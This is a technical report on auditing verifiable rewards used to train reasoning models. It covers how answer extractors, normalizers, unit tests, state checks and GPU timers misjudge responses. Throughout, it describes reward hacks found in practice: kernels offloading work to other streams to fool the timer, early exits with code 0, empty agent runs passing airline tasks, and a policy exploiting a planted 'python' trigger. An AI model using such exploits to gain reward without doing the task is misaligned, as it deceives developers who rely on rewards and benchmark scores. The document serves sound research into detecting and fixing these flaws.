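# Auditing verifiable reward signals: what the verifier sees, what it ignores, and how it can be gamed

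## Verifiable rewards and four questions to ask of them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a machine can check. A program or a second model checks each attempt, and the verdict becomes the reward that the model is trained to increase. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where they can compare an answer with a stored one or run the code. It is now an ordinary stage in building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

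The check behind a verifiable reward determines what the model learns, so an error in the check can become a habit of the model. Auditing the reward means finding out what the verdict depends on and how far a pass falls short of what people take it to show. The policy is the model being trained, and the verifier is whatever turns its response into a reward. A rollout is one sampled response, or one complete run when the policy works as an agent with tools. The reference is the stored correct answer, patch or solution that the verifier compares a response with.

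### The training loop

Each training step begins with prompts, such as competition problems. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt, which differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. The verifier returns a verdict on each rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make the passing rollouts more probable and the failing ones less so, and the updated policy goes on to the next prompts. The policy never receives a worked solution to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its best-known reasoning model, describes training with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps. That comes to more than five million verdicts, on rollouts that mostly go unread.

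The size of each push comes from the training algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier, at that time with a learned scoring model in place of a verifier. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward and A is its advantage, whose sign and size determine how the update changes the rollout's probability. Every token (word or word fragment) in the rollout gets the same A, so a good step and a mistake in the same passing response both become more likely. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

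When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group passes, the formula gives each pass an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each fail −√(p/(1 − p)). If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each pass gets 1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If only 1 passes, it gets 3.87. If all 16 pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no learning signal.

A lone pass is the case for an auditor to worry about. The formula uses only the rewards, so a single undeserved pass on a hard prompt gets the same 3.87 that a real solution would. Likewise, a correct rollout that the verifier wrongly rejects gets −3.87 if the other 15 in its group pass. These values are so large partly because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favors questions on which the rollouts nearly all agree, and that some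 researchers drop it for that reason. Dropping it weakens the signal from questions that the policy only occasionally gets right, which may be the most useful ones.

### Where the method came from

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer. The Tulu team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the word problems, the function compared the last number in the response with the stored answer. The team trained with PPO, an older algorithm that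 uses a separate network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simpler form of earlier work in which models learned from their own correct solutions or from the results of running code.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) spread with DeepSeek-R1. Its first version, R1-Zero, used no human-written solutions during reinforcement learning. The team rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. In a review at the end of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that RLVR underlies most open reasoning models.

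Most verifiers belong to one of four families. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference answer. Unit tests run the code in a response on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Model judges are language models that read a response, often alongside a reference or a list of criteria, and return a verdict. Proof checkers, such as Lean's, confirm that every step of a formal proof follows the rules of a logic. Developers often combine these families. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the model R1 was built on, describes using rules to check boxed answers, test cases to check solutions to programming problems, and a model to judge whether free-form answers match their references.

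### Why people expected these rewards to be hard to game

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Reward models are prone to it because a policy can find responses that score well but that no person would prefer. The DeepSeek-R1 team gave this as their reason for not using neural reward models when training on reasoning tasks. Rule-based checking seemed safer, and the DeepSeek-V3 report called it "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi record stronger claims. PRIME, a well-known training method, was presented with the claim that exact matching is unhackable, and Srivastava and Aggarwal wrote in a survey that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking, reasoning that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

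This is partly right, since a confident tone doesn't affect a string comparison and flattery doesn't affect a compiler. But a policy can still be rewarded for a broken program when every component works as its designers intended. If the tests leave out the inputs on which the program fails, it will compile, run and pass.

I suspect the word "deterministic" carries more of this argument than it can bear.

 

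*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, explains that R1 could manage without step-by-step scoring because mathematics and code have deterministic ground-truth answers. A deterministic verifier gives the same response the same verdict every time, so its mistakes are repeatable, and training can reinforce a repeatable mistake more easily than a one-off one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) builds on the distinction between random errors, which occur regardless of the prompt or response, and systematic errors, which depend on some property of them. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property.

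Tulu 3, the report that introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, includes samples of over-optimized outputs on prompts with checkable constraints. These outputs came from some of the runs that had moved far from the starting model.

### Counting a verifier's errors

Write r for the reward that the verifier gives and r* for the reward that the intended standard would give. A false positive is a response that is wrong by that standard and earns the reward anyway; a false negative is right and earns nothing. The two rates are conditional probabilities:

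false-positive rate = P(r = 1 given r* = 0)

false-negative rate = P(r = 0 given r* = 1)

A verifier can also crash or time out. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it returns any verdict. An audit should report coverage separately, because a training pipeline that scores a crash as 0 turns missing verdicts on correct responses into false negatives.

A low false-positive rate can mislead when the task is hard. If 20 of 1,000 rollouts are right, and a verifier accepts all 20 along with 3 percent of the wrong ones, it also rewards about 29 wrong responses, which is more than half of all the rewards. An auditor therefore needs to know the share of passes that are wrong as well as the two rates. That share changes as the policy gets better or worse at the task, even if the verifier stays the same.

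None of these quantities appears in the training logs, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that they cannot be recovered from the logs. The proof compares two cases that have the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and algorithm but differ in whether every accepted response is correct. Training never uses true correctness, so both cases generate the same logs with the same probabilities, and any alarm based on the logs alone is equally likely to go off in either case. This remains true if the logs include the parameters and gradients.

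The proof assumes that any pattern of correctness consistent with the verifier's verdicts is possible, which is stricter than real life. Someone who opens a rollout and redoes the sum can rule out most of those patterns, but only by using knowledge of arithmetic, which comes from outside the verifier. The proof shows that they can't be ruled out without such outside information. Auditors therefore use an oracle, a more trusted check of the intended goal, such as an expert reader or a much larger set of tests. Good oracles tend to be slow or expensive, since otherwise developers would train on them directly.

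### The four questions

Auditors can use an oracle to measure how often a verifier errs. To learn where to look for the errors, they need to read the check itself more closely, using four questions as a guide.

1. What object does the verifier score? The object scored is the exact thing on which the verdict depends, such as an extracted string, a program's exit code or the final state of a database. It is often much less than the whole response.
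2. What evidence does the verifier use? Evidence covers everything that the verifier reads or runs to reach its verdict, including the reference, the test inputs and the settings of the comparison.
3. What else moves the reward? Notation, layout or a stock phrase may change a verdict that ought to depend on correctness alone.
4. What claim do people rest on a pass? The claim might be "the bug is fixed" or "the model can do algebra", and it usually reaches well beyond the evidence.

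We can apply all four questions to a simple sum from the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The prompt asks for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The reference answer is 79.637. Suppose the verifier compares the contents of the last box with the reference answer character by character.

The verifier then scores only the six-character string in the box, so forty lines of careful working and a bare guess get the same score if the boxed answers match. A response that gives 79.637 in its last sentence but doesn't box it fails, because the verifier has nothing to extract.

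The verifier's evidence is the extracted string and the reference, and it applies a rule to compare them. It does no arithmetic. If someone had mistyped the reference as 76.937, the verifier would reject every correct response to this prompt and reward any response that gave the same wrong number. Inspecting the verifier's code would not reveal the error.

Several things besides correctness affect the reward. Some are deliberate design choices. DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight, and the Tulu team deducted 10 points from responses that hit the length limit before ending. An auditor has to separate out these effects before treating a rising reward as evidence of improving skill. Other effects are accidental. For example, the string 79.6370 fails a character comparison with 79.637, although both represent the same number. A tolerance of one percent would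 fix this but would also accept 80, so it would reduce false negatives while adding false positives.

Egashira and colleagues planted a cruder flaw to study its effects. One of their verifiers also accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and in one printed example it boxed −33.054 for this same sum. The word is the trigger, the property of a response that sets off a systematic error. The missing check is obvious here because the researchers removed it themselves, but someone auditing a verifier in ordinary use doesn't start with a list of triggers.

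The remaining question is what a pass lets us claim. A pass shows that the last boxed string in one rollout equals the stored reference string. To conclude that the answer is right, we must also trust the reference. To conclude that the model can add decimals, we need to test it on many new sums of different lengths and signs, with some assurance that it had not seen them before.

### The intended standard is a choice

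Whether a verifier's verdict is correct depends on the standard, which this report has so far taken for granted. Suppose a rollout writes −661.219 for the first subtraction, where the true value is −661.119, then makes an equal error in the other direction and boxes the correct answer, 79.637. Passing it is correct if the standard is a correct final answer, but a false positive if the standard is sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that the reward a designer intends, usually final-answer correctness, is already a choice. Srivastava and Aggarwal observe in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) that a reward on outcomes treats a lucky guess and a rigorous proof as identical.

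An audit's results depend on whether rollouts are judged by their final answers or their reasoning. Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts give the right answer and pass, but 12 of those contain flawed working. The other 40 give a wrong answer and fail. If we judge the rollouts by their final answers, the verifier's false-positive rate is zero. If we judge them by their reasoning, 52 are wrong and 12 of those passed, so the rate is 23 percent. The first figure may be the one that matters for a calculator. For a tutor that has to explain the sum to a child, the working matters most, and one in five rewards went to flawed working.

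## Which part of the output is scored

To judge a rollout by its final answer, a verifier first has to find that answer. A response to a competition problem can run to thousands of words, and an agent's run can include hundreds of commands. The verifier reduces all of this to something small enough to check. If y is the response, e is the extraction step and c is the comparison, then

verdict = c(e(y), reference)

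If a right response and a wrong one have the same e(y), they get the same verdict no matter how much c is improved. An auditor can therefore test an extraction step by looking for such a pair.

### Finding the answer in the working

The crudest rule takes the first number in the response. If the reference answer is 42, a response that opens with "42 looks tempting" and ends with "Final answer: 45" passes, because the rule checks only the 42.

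Taking the last number, as the Tulu team did for word problems, works better because solutions usually end with their answers. But "The total is 45, up from 42" still passes when the correct answer is 42. XTuner, an open training toolkit, offers this rule for school word problems, along with a stricter one that accepts only a number written after four hash signs. Its code searches only the last 300 characters of a response. A comment in the code describes this as a safe approximation for 300 tokens, though 300 tokens of English are usually more than 1,000 characters long.

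An extractor can contain many such decisions. The one in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) also keeps only the last 300 characters, so a correct response earns nothing if it goes on to check its work for another 300 characters after the answer line. By default, the extractor takes the text after the last "Answer:", drops everything up to the last equals sign, and deletes spaces and a list of unit words. Both "x >= 5" and "x = 5" therefore become 5, as do "5 inches" and "5 cm". A strict mode instead takes the last box in the final 100 characters and requires an exact match. When the reference is 5, it rejects a boxed "x >= 5", but it also rejects a boxed "x = 5".

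If a verifier scores only the last boxed answer, a response can give more than one answer without penalty. The verifier extracts the same answer from a response that boxes 45 and then 42 as an alternative as from one that boxes only 42. But rejecting every response with several boxes would reject some correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example where the correct answer is two lists of numbers and the response boxes each list separately. The checker in the training framework verl accepted this response, while Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker from Hugging Face, rejected it.

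An extraction rule can also miss many correct answers. The extractor for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard looked for the ending "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models solved the problem but phrased the ending differently, so the extractor found no answer. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems. Scores for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Some of the gain came from better parsing and comparison, introduced at the same time. If a developer had trained on the old rule, the policy could have raised its reward just by learning to end with the expected sentence.

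### Tool calls, printed text and exit codes

A model makes a tool call by writing a request that other software carries out, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Some verifiers use a pattern to find a JSON object anywhere in the response. They extract the same object from a response that makes the right call and from one that only quotes the call and says the model won't make it. Proper parsers can also lose information. If an email request has two recipient fields with different addresses, many parsers keep only one and don't report an error. The verifier may keep the right address while the program that sends the email keeps the wrong one.

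A code verifier may check what a program prints or what its functions return. A function that prints 120 but returns nothing is useless to other code that calls it. A verifier that searches the printed text for 120 can't distinguish it from a function that returns 120.

An exit code is the number a program passes to the operating system when it ends, with 0 meaning success. Test runners normally return a nonzero code if any test fails, so the exit code is a convenient summary of the whole test suite. But a program that exits with code 0 before the first test comparison gets the same result as one that passes every test, because a verifier that reads only the exit code doesn't check that each expected test ran and passed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this early exit among the known reward hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes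 training environments that deliberately allowed this hack, to study what a policy would do with it.

SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, checks the results of individual tests. It extracts these results from the printed log by pattern matching, so its verdict depends on the parser as well as the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the original parser missed many test cases. According to the benchmark's documentation, a patch counts as unresolved if the tests ran and did not pass, and as an error if the run could not produce a result. Auditors need to keep these two outcomes separate.

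### Deliberately buggy verifiers

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find the ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short Python functions. For each task, Ray wrote a buggy verifier, with faults such as accepting the first number or trusting printed text, and paired it with a stricter one. A generator altered answers in known ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer or changing a tool's name, and labeled each result right or wrong. Both verifiers scored the same cases.

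Ray repeated this with ten random seeds, drawing 200 mathematics responses, 500 tool calls and 100 programs for each. The buggy verifiers had average false-positive rates of 0.832 for mathematics, 0.869 for tool calls and 0.557 for code. The strict verifiers accepted no wrong cases. Ray also added the missing checks one at a time to see which mattered.

| Verifier | Starting rule and its false-positive rate | Checks in the order Ray added them, with the rate after each |
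|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | First number anywhere: 0.833 | Marked final answer: 0.233; no contradictory final answers: 0.233; tight numeric tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | Required keys present: 0.874 | Tool name: 0.748; argument values: 0.374; no extra keys: 0.248; no duplicate keys: 0.124; nothing but one JSON object: 0 |
| Code | Printed text counts: 0.550 | Returned values only: 0.260; hidden tests: 0; function name: 0; time limit: 0 |

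For mathematics, most of the improvement came from changing which part of the output was scored. Once the verifier required a marked final answer, it accepted 28 of 120 wrong responses instead of 100. The code verifier accepted wrong responses less than half as often once it stopped accepting printed text. A check that caught no additional wrong responses, such as the time limit, may still be worth having, because an earlier check could have caught the same ones first.

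The zeros for tool calls and code are weaker evidence than they look because those sets contained no correct cases. A verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. Ray ran a separate test on 20 programs, 4 of them correct. The strict verifier accepted those 4 and rejected the other 16, while the buggy one accepted all 20.

Ray then replayed some of the cases on existing open-source software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics responses and all 40 correct ones. In all ten false positives, the reference value appeared in a sentence without the marker that Ray's strict verifier required. According to a copy of Math-Verify's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the library tries patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general, which helps explain how it can pick up a value that has no marker.

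Whether those ten are errors depends on the contract, the set of answer forms that a verifier's developers declare it to handle. Math-Verify's developers built it to find answers in many formats, including inside a sentence. A developer who has told the policy to mark its final answer would want those responses to fail. Ray also tried a narrower checker based on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 right ones, but its coverage was 76 percent, compared with 90 percent for Math-Verify.

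In the replay on jsonschema, a library that checks JSON against a declared structure, coverage was zero because the library failed to parse any of the 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none of them, so its false-positive rate was also zero, but the run doesn't show whether the library can tell a good call from a bad one.

To test how such errors affect optimization, Ray let simple optimizers choose among fixed response templates. One of them gave more weight to templates that earned reward. With the buggy mathematics verifier, it reached an average reward of 0.972, although the strict verifier accepted only 16.9% of the same responses. For tool calls, the average reward was 1.000 and the strict verifier accepted 17.8%. When the strict verifiers supplied the reward, the optimizer averaged 0.906 in mathematics and 0.916 for tool calls. In 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call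 trials, a search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong response that the buggy verifier accepted.

Ray tested all of this on toy tasks, with planted bugs and test cases aimed at them. The 0.832 therefore reflects Ray's mix of cases and isn't an estimate for any verifier in use. Ray didn't train a language model, and a trained policy might rarely write the responses that the generator produced. In the optimizer experiments, the strict verifier served as ground truth, so any mistake it shared with the buggy one would have gone unnoticed. The method needs only ordinary Python on a local machine, though, and runs before any training begins.

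### An agent's final message and the state it leaves

When an agent handles a customer's cancellation, a verifier can score the agent's final message or the resulting state of the database. The agent can write "Your booking is canceled" without canceling anything. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifiers automatically. The researchers instruct it to rely on the database for any point that can be checked there.

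In one banking example, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and log the verification. The researchers removed only the logging step from a successful run, so the customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation. A verifier from an ordinary coding agent accepted the conversation as proof and passed the altered run. The verifier from Veritas required the database record and rejected the run, which matched the benchmark's official verdict.

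Scoring only the final state has a different weakness. *Anchor* (2026) describes a reward for business software that grades the final records, regardless of how the agent produced them. This works when the task requires a change. But when the right action is to leave the records unchanged, an agent that investigates and properly refuses gets the same score as one that does nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured the effect of this in τ-bench, which simulates customers of an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35 percent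 of the airline tasks. Some tasks checked only whether the agent's reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass them. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that a model judge accepted an empty reply wherever the expected answer was "N/A".

The airline problem was still present in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, in late 2026, despite many repairs. The project's documentation, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes, including clearer instructions and the removal of incorrect expected actions. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the τ³-bench release. But a November 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues, which cites the benchmark's March 2026 release, found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. A run that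 did nothing received full marks on 23 of them, nearly half of the 50-task set.

The benchmark's software can already check whether an agent made an expected call or gave the customer required information, but those 23 tasks use neither check. Requiring the agent to look up the booking, or to tell the customer that the rules forbid the change, would distinguish a refusal from a run in which the agent did nothing.

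An agent that does nothing fails more reliably where every task asks for a new result. In the same audit, it failed all 72 usable tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and its science edition. But a verifier that rejects an empty run can still accept a flawed one. On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, a reference run with a required step removed or an argument slightly changed. On average, it rejected only 53 percent of the near-misses for those tasks.

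A state check also covers only the parts of the state that its developers thought to inspect. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that asks for a log-archiving program, written in C, that watches a folder for new files. The verifier checks for a running process with the right name, the output files and the expected counts, all of which a short script in another language could produce. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the state that should not have changed. This would catch an agent that cancels the right booking but also damages someone else's.

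### Timing as the object scored

Some rewards depend on how fast a program runs. GPU kernels are small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write them. The reward was the reference kernel's running time divided by the new kernel's, so a kernel that took half as long as the reference earned 2.

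The tasks and the timer came from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and several streams can run at once. KernelBench put markers on the main stream before and after the kernel ran and measured the time between them. If the kernel sent its work to another stream, the GPU could reach the end marker before the calculation finished, and the measured time would be too short. The output was still correct, because the program waited for all the work to finish before checking it.

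In an early version of the training, 82 of the 250 generated kernels did this. The reported overall speedup was 18 times, although the actual computation ran no faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream before recording the end. Other kernels returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the values, after the timer had stopped. To catch these, they added a test that the output is an ordinary block of numbers already in memory. With these fixes, their final results show an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

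KernelBench's correctness check could also credit a new kernel with the reference kernel's output. *Kevin* (2025), another project that trained a model on these tasks, found that the new kernel's output could be stored in the same memory the reference kernel had just used for its own. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass, because the reference's values were still there for the rest. The project fixed this by running the new kernel first.

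*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that agents still hid work from the GPU timer, so its evaluation software forbids multiple streams. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) moves the clock into a separate process and times the whole interval, including work on any thread, stream or process. This measurement is closer to the time a user would wait, but it also includes delays unrelated to the kernel, so a small real speedup may be harder to detect.

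## Comparing an answer with the reference

Once a verifier has extracted an answer, it compares two short strings, the answer and the reference. A correct answer can take several forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 50%, so developers add steps that ignore some differences. Each of these steps also ignores differences that matter in some problems.

### Normalization, tolerance and symbolic equality

Most answer checkers first normalize both strings by deleting or rewriting whatever the developers regard as mere notation. If both results are numbers, they check whether the numbers are close enough. Otherwise, they use a computer algebra system such as SymPy to check whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero.

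ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker adapted from the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models, does all of this. Its normalizer deletes percent signs, trailing periods and a long list of units and other words, including "monkey" and "soldier", which presumably come from particular word problems. It also deletes "am", "pm", "increase" and "decrease", so 5 am and 5 pm both become 5, and a 10% increase matches a 10% decrease.

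NVIDIA's string checker is too lenient on some answers and too strict on others. Its normalizer removes the line drawn over recurring digits, so 0.3 passes when the reference is 0.3 with a line over the 3, meaning 0.333... It also deletes commas between digits to handle numbers such as 1,234, which turns the pair of solutions "1, 2" into 12. After normalizing, the checker requires an exact match, so it rejects 1/2 when the reference is 0.5.

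Normalization can damage the reference as well. ModelScope's code runs the reference through the same routine it uses to extract answers from responses. If a dataset stores 1/2 without a box around it, the routine takes the last number it finds, so the reference becomes 2. The verifier then rejects a response that boxes 1/2 and accepts one that boxes 2. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* (2025) puts a box around every reference before parsing it.

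For numbers, ModelScope's code allows a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000, which works roughly like this:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The margin is 0.01% of the reference, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000, but 1,001 fails when it is 1,000. If the reference is a million, any answer within 100 of it passes. This is reasonable for a measured length but not for a counting problem, where an answer that is off by one is wrong. To allow for percentages, the code also accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100, so both 0.05 and 500 pass when the reference is 5.

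Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places has the opposite weakness. CAMEL-AI's wrapper for Math-Verify rounds to six places by default, which separates 10,001 from 10,000 but rounds both 0.0000001 and 0.0000004 to zero.

A symbolic test can show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, but it ignores the form of the answer, so if the problem is to factor x² + 2x + 1, a response that just repeats that expression passes. Some checkers, including ModelScope's, also compare the numerical values of the two expressions and can accept 1.4142 for √2, which is an error only if the problem asked for an exact value.

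These comparisons are reliable only if the software has read the expression correctly. The old parser for the Open LLM Leaderboard reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0, and it could not read intervals or matrices. When Hugging Face replaced it, average scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), where answers are often sets or matrices.

### Rewriting correct answers

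Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested these steps without anyone having to judge an answer. Xin rewrote a reference answer in a way that could not change its meaning, such as adding a period at the end. The rewritten answer is still correct, so a verifier that rejects it has produced a proven false negative. If the change must alter the value, such as adding 1, accepting the result is a proven false positive. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, in which programmers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output.

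Xin used 4,990 distinct answers. Most came from existing mathematics datasets, but sets and intervals made up only 0.1 percent of those, so Xin added 2,000 synthetic answers in standard forms. Xin then applied 43 transformations and ran four verifiers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics, and one that looks for plain expressions such as 3/4. The third was a string normalizer derived from DeepSeekMath's code. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, then SymPy.

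Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the verifier's contract covered the form of the answer. For example, if a string normalizer expects an already extracted answer, its rejection of a boxed answer doesn't count as an error. Xin defined the contracts using their own judgment and published them so that others could dispute them.

| Verifier | Rewrites within contract | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted out of all 31,266 rewrites |
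|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

All of these rewrites were correct, so a perfect verifier would have accepted every one. The verifiers' contracts differ, and so do the inputs behind each percentage, although Xin describes the range of 53.8 to 95.2 percent as a comparison on identical inputs. The last column compares all four verifiers on the same 31,266 rewrites, using Xin's rates for forms outside each contract. The spread remains large, but the string normalizer no longer has the highest acceptance rate. It also falls behind the cascade when Xin leaves out the synthetic answers, accepting 87.8 percent compared with the cascade's 88.3 percent.

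Hugging Face's evaluation guide reports that one checker accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers, and attributes the failures to LaTeX parsing. Xin ran the audit to explain this figure and found much simpler causes. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0 percent of in-contract failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1 percent in its plain configuration. Both configurations accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction when a period or line break followed it.

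These shares depend heavily on the mix of tests, because about half of the 31,266 rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2 percent of those rewrites and 37.5 percent of the rewritten sets, so whitespace and punctuation account for more of the total because Xin tested them 25 times as often. The way a program passes answers to the library may matter too. Xin's printed examples are bare pieces of LaTeX, whereas CAMEL-AI's wrapper has an option to add the usual mathematical delimiters to help the library parse them. A training pipeline normally passes the whole response, so a stray period may cause fewer rejections there.

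Math-Verify's two configurations disagreed on 49.9 percent of the 31,266 rewrites. Of these rewrites, 8,313 were in forms that, by Xin's contracts, the plain configuration isn't meant to handle, such as sets and unreduced fractions. Xin's rates for each form imply that these account for a little under half of the disagreements. The configurations still disagree on about 36 percent of the remaining 22,953 rewrites. The choice of configuration could therefore change a paper's results, so naming Math-Verify alone isn't enough. Xin recommends also reporting the verifier's version, extraction settings and runtime. The version matters because checkers change. The UK AI Security Institute's *MATH*, an implementation of a standard mathematics benchmark, offers several scorers, and a May 2026 release fixed how it normalizes dollar signs and spaces in LaTeX.

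The cascade shows why coverage needs its own column. It accepted every rewrite it reached a verdict on, but its parser failed on 3,967 others and it returned nothing. The string normalizer always returned a verdict, and Xin's disagreement figures imply that it rejected nearly all of those 3,967. The two failures would look the same during training. NVIDIA's training environment turns any verifier exception into a reward of 0 and reports the response as incorrect. But an engineer would fix the failures differently, by repairing the parser in the cascade and the comparison rules in the normalizer. Where a verifier returned no verdicts on a form, Xin reports no rate, which avoids misleading zeros like the one for jsonschema in Ray's replay.

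Xin also tested the tolerance problem directly, with 1,287 answers that were off by one. The string normalizer and both Math-Verify configurations rejected all of them. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its false-positive rate was 16.0 percent, but that rate depends on the mix of large and small answers in the test. It would be zero on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, and could be 100 percent on counting problems with large answers.

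### Correct answers among the rejections

Xin's rewrites show which forms of an answer a verifier can misjudge, but not how often a policy will write them. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from real responses instead. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected.

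Two language models reread the remaining 226,000 rejected responses, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. Because they sampled only responses that both models had passed, the check does not show how many correct answers the models missed.

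The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the response or the reference. In one case, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model had answered "odd". The next most common cause was formatting, followed by notation, such as writing the interval (−∞, −5) as k < −5. For a few of the examples, whether the answer should count as correct depends on the intended standard. Xu and colleagues' list of false negatives includes 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%, and 85.71 for 600/7. A teacher who asked for an exact fraction would mark the second one wrong.

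The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected responses, so it is not the false-negative rate, which is a share of the correct ones. To calculate that rate, we also need to know how many correct responses the verifier accepted. Xu and colleagues sampled about a million responses. If the verifier had accepted 700,000 correct ones, the false-negative rate would be 87,000 wrongly rejected responses out of 787,000 correct ones, or 11 percent. If it had accepted only 100,000, the rate would be 47 percent.

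Researchers have already mixed these up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-negative rate correctly and describes the TinyV result accurately in its text, but the caption to its opening diagram presents the 38 percent as a rate of false negatives. Xin then cites the 38 percent as a reported false-negative rate and calls the audit's own measurements a lower bound on it. They can't be, because one Math-Verify configuration rejected 46 percent of the correct rewrites within its contract.

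Even with the same denominator, the two methods would give different rates. Xin's overall rates depend on how many rewrites of each kind the audit generated, while Xu and colleagues' depend on how often one model wrote each form. Few of Xin's rewrites resemble the loosely worded answers that caused most trouble in the real responses. The verifiers also differed. Rewriting answers is a good way to find a bug and check that a fix worked. But to estimate how many correct rollouts will lose their reward, a developer needs to sample rollouts from the policy they are about to train, and sample again as its outputs change.

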